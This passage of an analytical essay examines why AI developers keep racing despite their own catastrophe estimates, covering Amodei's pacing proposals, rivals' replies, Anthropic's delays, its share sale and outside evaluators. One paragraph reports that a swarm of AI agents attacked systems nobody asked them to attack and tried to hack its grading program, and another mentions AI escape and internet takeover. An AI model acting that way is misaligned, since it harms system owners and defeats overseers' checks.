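The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* collects many statements by AI developers about the risk of catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" as his probability of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI. The former head of the OpenAI team working on the control of superintelligence said only that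 his figure was between 10% and 90%. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

If each of them had no rivals and took the estimate as the chance of his own death, the break-even formula gives the smallest prize that would justify going ahead:

| | Stated risk | Prize needed, compared with own loss |
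|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 10% to 25% | One-ninth to one-third |
| Legg | 5% to 50% | One-nineteenth to equal |
| Former head of the OpenAI team | 10% to 90% | One-ninth to nine times |

These estimates are rough, with Legg's highest figure ten times his lowest, and they don't all describe the same event, since Amodei's includes disasters that many people would survive. Even so, they are all far above the risk of about 0.14% that unlimited wealth would justify for a rich founder under the middle assumptions in Jones's model. A selfish founder who believes the risk is 10% and goes ahead must therefore want something besides consumption, such as power or a much longer life, or must think that refusing would reduce the risk only slightly.

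### Why they build anyway

Elon Musk once described AI as far more dangerous than nuclear weapons and later founded an AI company. In June 2025, he said he had been dragging his feet until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. This is the argument from added risk, applied to the case where rivals are certain to build. It removes a reason to stay out, but a developer also needs something to gain by joining. Musk thought AI would most likely turn out well, and said that even if it didn't, he would like to be alive to see it happen. He would gain that satisfaction even if a catastrophe followed, whereas a fortune would arrive only after a safe win.

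In a November 2025 CBS News interview, *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*, Amodei agreed that AI is "an experiment" and said Anthropic was trying to put guardrails on it. A year later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a halt or pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He wrote that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe they could not.

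The benefits of AI clearly matter to Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that they could not have treated fifty years ago. But he could benefit from a cure even if a rival's AI discovered it. Cures are therefore a reason to want somebody to build advanced AI soon, but only his other two reasons explain why Anthropic should be among the first. According to Quartz, he also acknowledged the financial incentive in an earlier essay, where he described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap".

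Amodei argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers work, and so rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He is right that the risk depends on care, and the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Polborn assume the same. But in those models, rivals give each developer a reason to be less careful.

Amodei calls his answer to this problem a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a safety practice, the practice attracts staff and customers, and other companies copy it to keep up. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. If this works well enough, everybody is safer than if Anthropic had never existed.

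He concedes that the example works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Whether Anthropic lowers the total risk depends on which effect is larger. Suppose the risk would be 20% without Anthropic and its example removes four percentage points. The company then lowers the risk to 19% if speeding up the field adds three points, but raises it to 21% if that adds five. Nobody has measured either effect, and a founder who wants to stay in the race will find it easy to believe that the company lowers the risk. Every developer that thinks it is the safest has the same motive to hurry, which is the source of Tan's "saviour premium".

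In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei claims developers can build AI safely but doesn't explain why he believes this, or why he would find out in time if he were wrong. The promise to stop is worth little without a reason to think he would find out in time. thezvi also notes Amodei's admission that a company can set an example from second place, which weakens the case for leading.

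A few people in the field have a different reason, which is that they don't regard human extinction as much of a loss. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, a training method, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI killed us all and took our place. For someone who believes it wouldn't be, L includes at most their own death, and perhaps nothing.

### Incentives or disbelief

Yudkowsky and Soares think explanations based on incentives are somewhat overdone. They grant that these cynical explanations may hold a little truth, but they consider self-deception and habit more important. Max Valier, an Austrian who built a rocket car, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the lead he insisted was safe. When these men hurt themselves, they were misjudging a danger rather than passing it on to others.

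Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people who trade estimates of doom at work get used to risks far higher than a bridge engineer would accept. Bridge engineers aim for less than one chance in 100,000 of a serious structural failure in fifty years. Founders also tend to be optimists, because people who thought in 2015 that AI would probably kill everyone did not go on to found OpenAI. Some leaders may also repeat the arguments for danger without really expecting to die. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that when OpenAI began, people at the labs didn't justify their work by saying that China would otherwise get there first. That concern could still be a real motive now, but it is a poor explanation of how the race started.

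This puts them closer to Barnett than one might expect, since they too put what people believe ahead of the structure of the game.

The opposing view is that many leaders who expect to build AGI would gladly take a year or two for safety testing if their rivals did the same. Very few want a permanent ban, because they think the benefits are worth some risk. They go faster than they would like because each counts only the risk it adds, and because a slight lead may mean the difference between huge profits and bankruptcy. On this view, a chief executive can believe a 10% estimate of the risk and still race.

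Racing doesn't show whether a developer underestimates the risk or knowingly accepts it. If the true risk is 10%, a developer that thinks it is 1% and a developer that knows it is 10% but accepts it for the prize will build the same data centres. Developers' statements don't settle the question either. An executive who talks about extinction may be sincere, or may have noticed that such talk brings attention and funding, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect it did in 2015. An executive who dismisses the danger may be protecting the company from lawsuits.

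Changes in behaviour are more informative. A developer that underestimated the danger should slow down when it learns more, whatever its rivals do, but one under pressure from rivals should slow down when they do and ask for rules that bind everyone in the meantime. Developers showed some of both patterns in 2026.

### Offers to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses this as a promise that Anthropic would never have to keep, because one rival would always refuse. We would expect a developer in a stag hunt to make such a conditional offer. But the offer requires nothing of the developer until the others accept, so a developer with no wish to slow down could make it too.

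Amodei went further in his September essay. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons for his change of mind. First, AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that such a swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because researchers could not learn much from the weak models they had about how powerful ones go wrong. Now he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

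So new information moved him, and this fits the view that developers had been misjudging the danger. The plan he proposed fits the other view. It has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle.
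3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic took only the first step, bringing in evaluators, without waiting for other developers. Evaluators reduce a company's privacy but have little effect on its lead, whereas slowing down alone could make it lose the race. Amodei said that a coordinated slowdown would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A developer that reasons from added risk would also bring in evaluators on its own but slow down only if others did.

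*Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for antitrust permission so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace. This request also fits poorly with the claim that the race has no coordination problem. If each company were already going at the pace it thought best for everyone, none would have much reason to seek limits on all of them.

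Developers may also call for a slowdown for commercial reasons, since firms that agree to compete less can protect their profits as well as their lives. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower one. The leading firm benefits from any rule that keeps its rivals from catching up. Amodei may still have been sincere, but his proposal would have suited Anthropic even if he wasn't.

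His rivals answered quickly. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote in a reply quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised that OpenAI would let in evaluators. Musk endorsed the call but said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not protect against a system that escaped from inside the company, and every developer could keep using its best models to build better ones.

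Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on the partisan website Freedom Bunker. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Anthropic's Dianne Penn told CNBC. A developer caught in a prisoner's dilemma would also keep competing until an agreement was in force, so the releases don't prove the critics right, but they suggest that the companies have given up very little to back what they said in September.

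Governments were less interested. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Donald Trump refused because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed the plan as a "Cold War playbook". Each response would make the other side more confident that its rival will build regardless. That confidence may be misplaced, because Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Chinese companies release strong models almost every month, but they may be following close behind the leaders without trying to pass them. If so, slower frontier development in America would slow them as well.

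### Zuckerberg's refusal

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a joint slowdown on 15 September. He wrote that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to go at the pace that safe training requires (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He reached much the same conclusion as the shared-cost argument, but for different reasons. He argued that a lab that neglects safety will face significant liability and will fall behind because users won't trust its products, whereas the shared-cost argument relies on the risk that everyone dies. Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it more secure, without first asking anyone else to delay.

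The delay is evidence that competition does not make all restraint impossible. It fits the commercial case for safety, since a company has good reason to fix a product that could embarrass it or injure its customers. Meta had also just agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it had designed its social networks to addict children, so it had recently seen how expensive liability can be and had a reason to look responsible.

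But neither incentive covers extinction, so a company can respond well to both and still underinvest in preventing it. Amodei accepts that companies should be liable for the harm they cause but denies that liability is enough by itself, in a passage that thezvi quotes with approval.

Zuckerberg also said that Meta was committing most of its computing power to serving users and not to AI that improves itself. If so, Meta adds less of the risk that most worries Amodei, but it still affects what other developers do. A month later, Forlini (2026) argued in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that Meta's progress had ended any hope of pacing, since coordination fails if one party doesn't comply. That is too strong as a general rule, because the others can wait for a while if the party that refuses is years behind. It becomes more plausible once that party has caught up.

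### What Anthropic did alone

In 2023 Anthropic pledged not to release certain models until it had safeguards able to contain them, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*. In May 2025 its researchers could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help a novice make a biological weapon, so Anthropic released it with stricter protections than any earlier model. The policy was voluntary at the time, and Anthropic judged its own compliance. The policy also gave the company a commercial reason to finish safeguards early, as its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, indicated when he said, "We really don't want to impact customers."

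Anthropic made a larger sacrifice in 2026, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. The model was good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", Tech Trenches reports. This suggests that Anthropic won't take every risk to stay ahead. It is weaker evidence of how the company would treat a risk of extinction, because people would survive a wave of hacking and could sue or punish Anthropic.

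On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety and security work was not good enough by then. It had used the time to move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable.

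If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, six weeks would be about half its lead. In Tan's model, giving up the lead would save nobody. Anthropic's managers judged that there was a risk not worth taking alone, so they must see their position differently. They may think their own system would add to the danger even if others build, as it does when each system can fail separately. Or they may think they are far enough ahead to be careful and still win, like the leading state in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

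Alternatively, the delay may have hurt Anthropic less than it seems. Better security also protects a very valuable asset from thieves. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when the safety work is finished. It still believes that some part of the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to them carries legal risk. Other critics accused Anthropic of missing a deadline and calling it restraint. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the news. The rise suggests that the delay didn't alarm investors, but it doesn't show that they welcomed it, because funds that track a share index had to buy the shares that day.

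Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help make future models more capable. Amodei wants the US Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, so he would accept a wait four to six times as long if his American competitors had to accept it too. We would expect this if Anthropic's pace depends on fear of rivals as well as a low estimate of the danger. A company that only underestimated the risk would see no need for the longer wait, and one that didn't care about its lead could adopt it today. There are other possible explanations for the gap. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time, and a company with a small lead might want a mandatory wait to stop others from catching up.

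### Investors and evaluators

When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October, it warned investors that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and 93 of the filing's 335 pages listed risks, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). The law requires such disclosures, and companies write them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of what anyone at Anthropic believes. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking people to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

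Investors put $81.3 billion into Anthropic's share sale in November, the largest on record, according to Freedom Bunker. Barnett had argued that companies have a reason to be careful because billions of dollars of equity are at risk. But extinction would make every other investment worthless too, so an investor who chose a supermarket chain over Anthropic would lose just as much. Since one person's purchase hardly changes the chance of extinction, an investor can believe the warning about it and buy the shares without misjudging their own interests. The listing also made it easier for founders and staff to sell some of their shares before anyone knows how the race ends.

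David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has argued that if Amodei truly believes AI could end humanity, he shouldn't be running Anthropic. This applies the shared-cost argument to one person, and it has the same gap. Amodei can consistently hold that belief and run Anthropic if he also thinks that others would build the technology without him and that Anthropic makes them more careful. Outsiders can't simply take his word for the second claim, so they need the evaluators to check it.

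METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, began this work at Anthropic in the autumn. In November it found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to Freedom Bunker. thezvi writes that the labs have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, because even well-meaning labs have intellectual property to hide. Protecting trade secrets, which are part of what the companies are racing for, therefore makes it harder to expose the hidden progress that undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.
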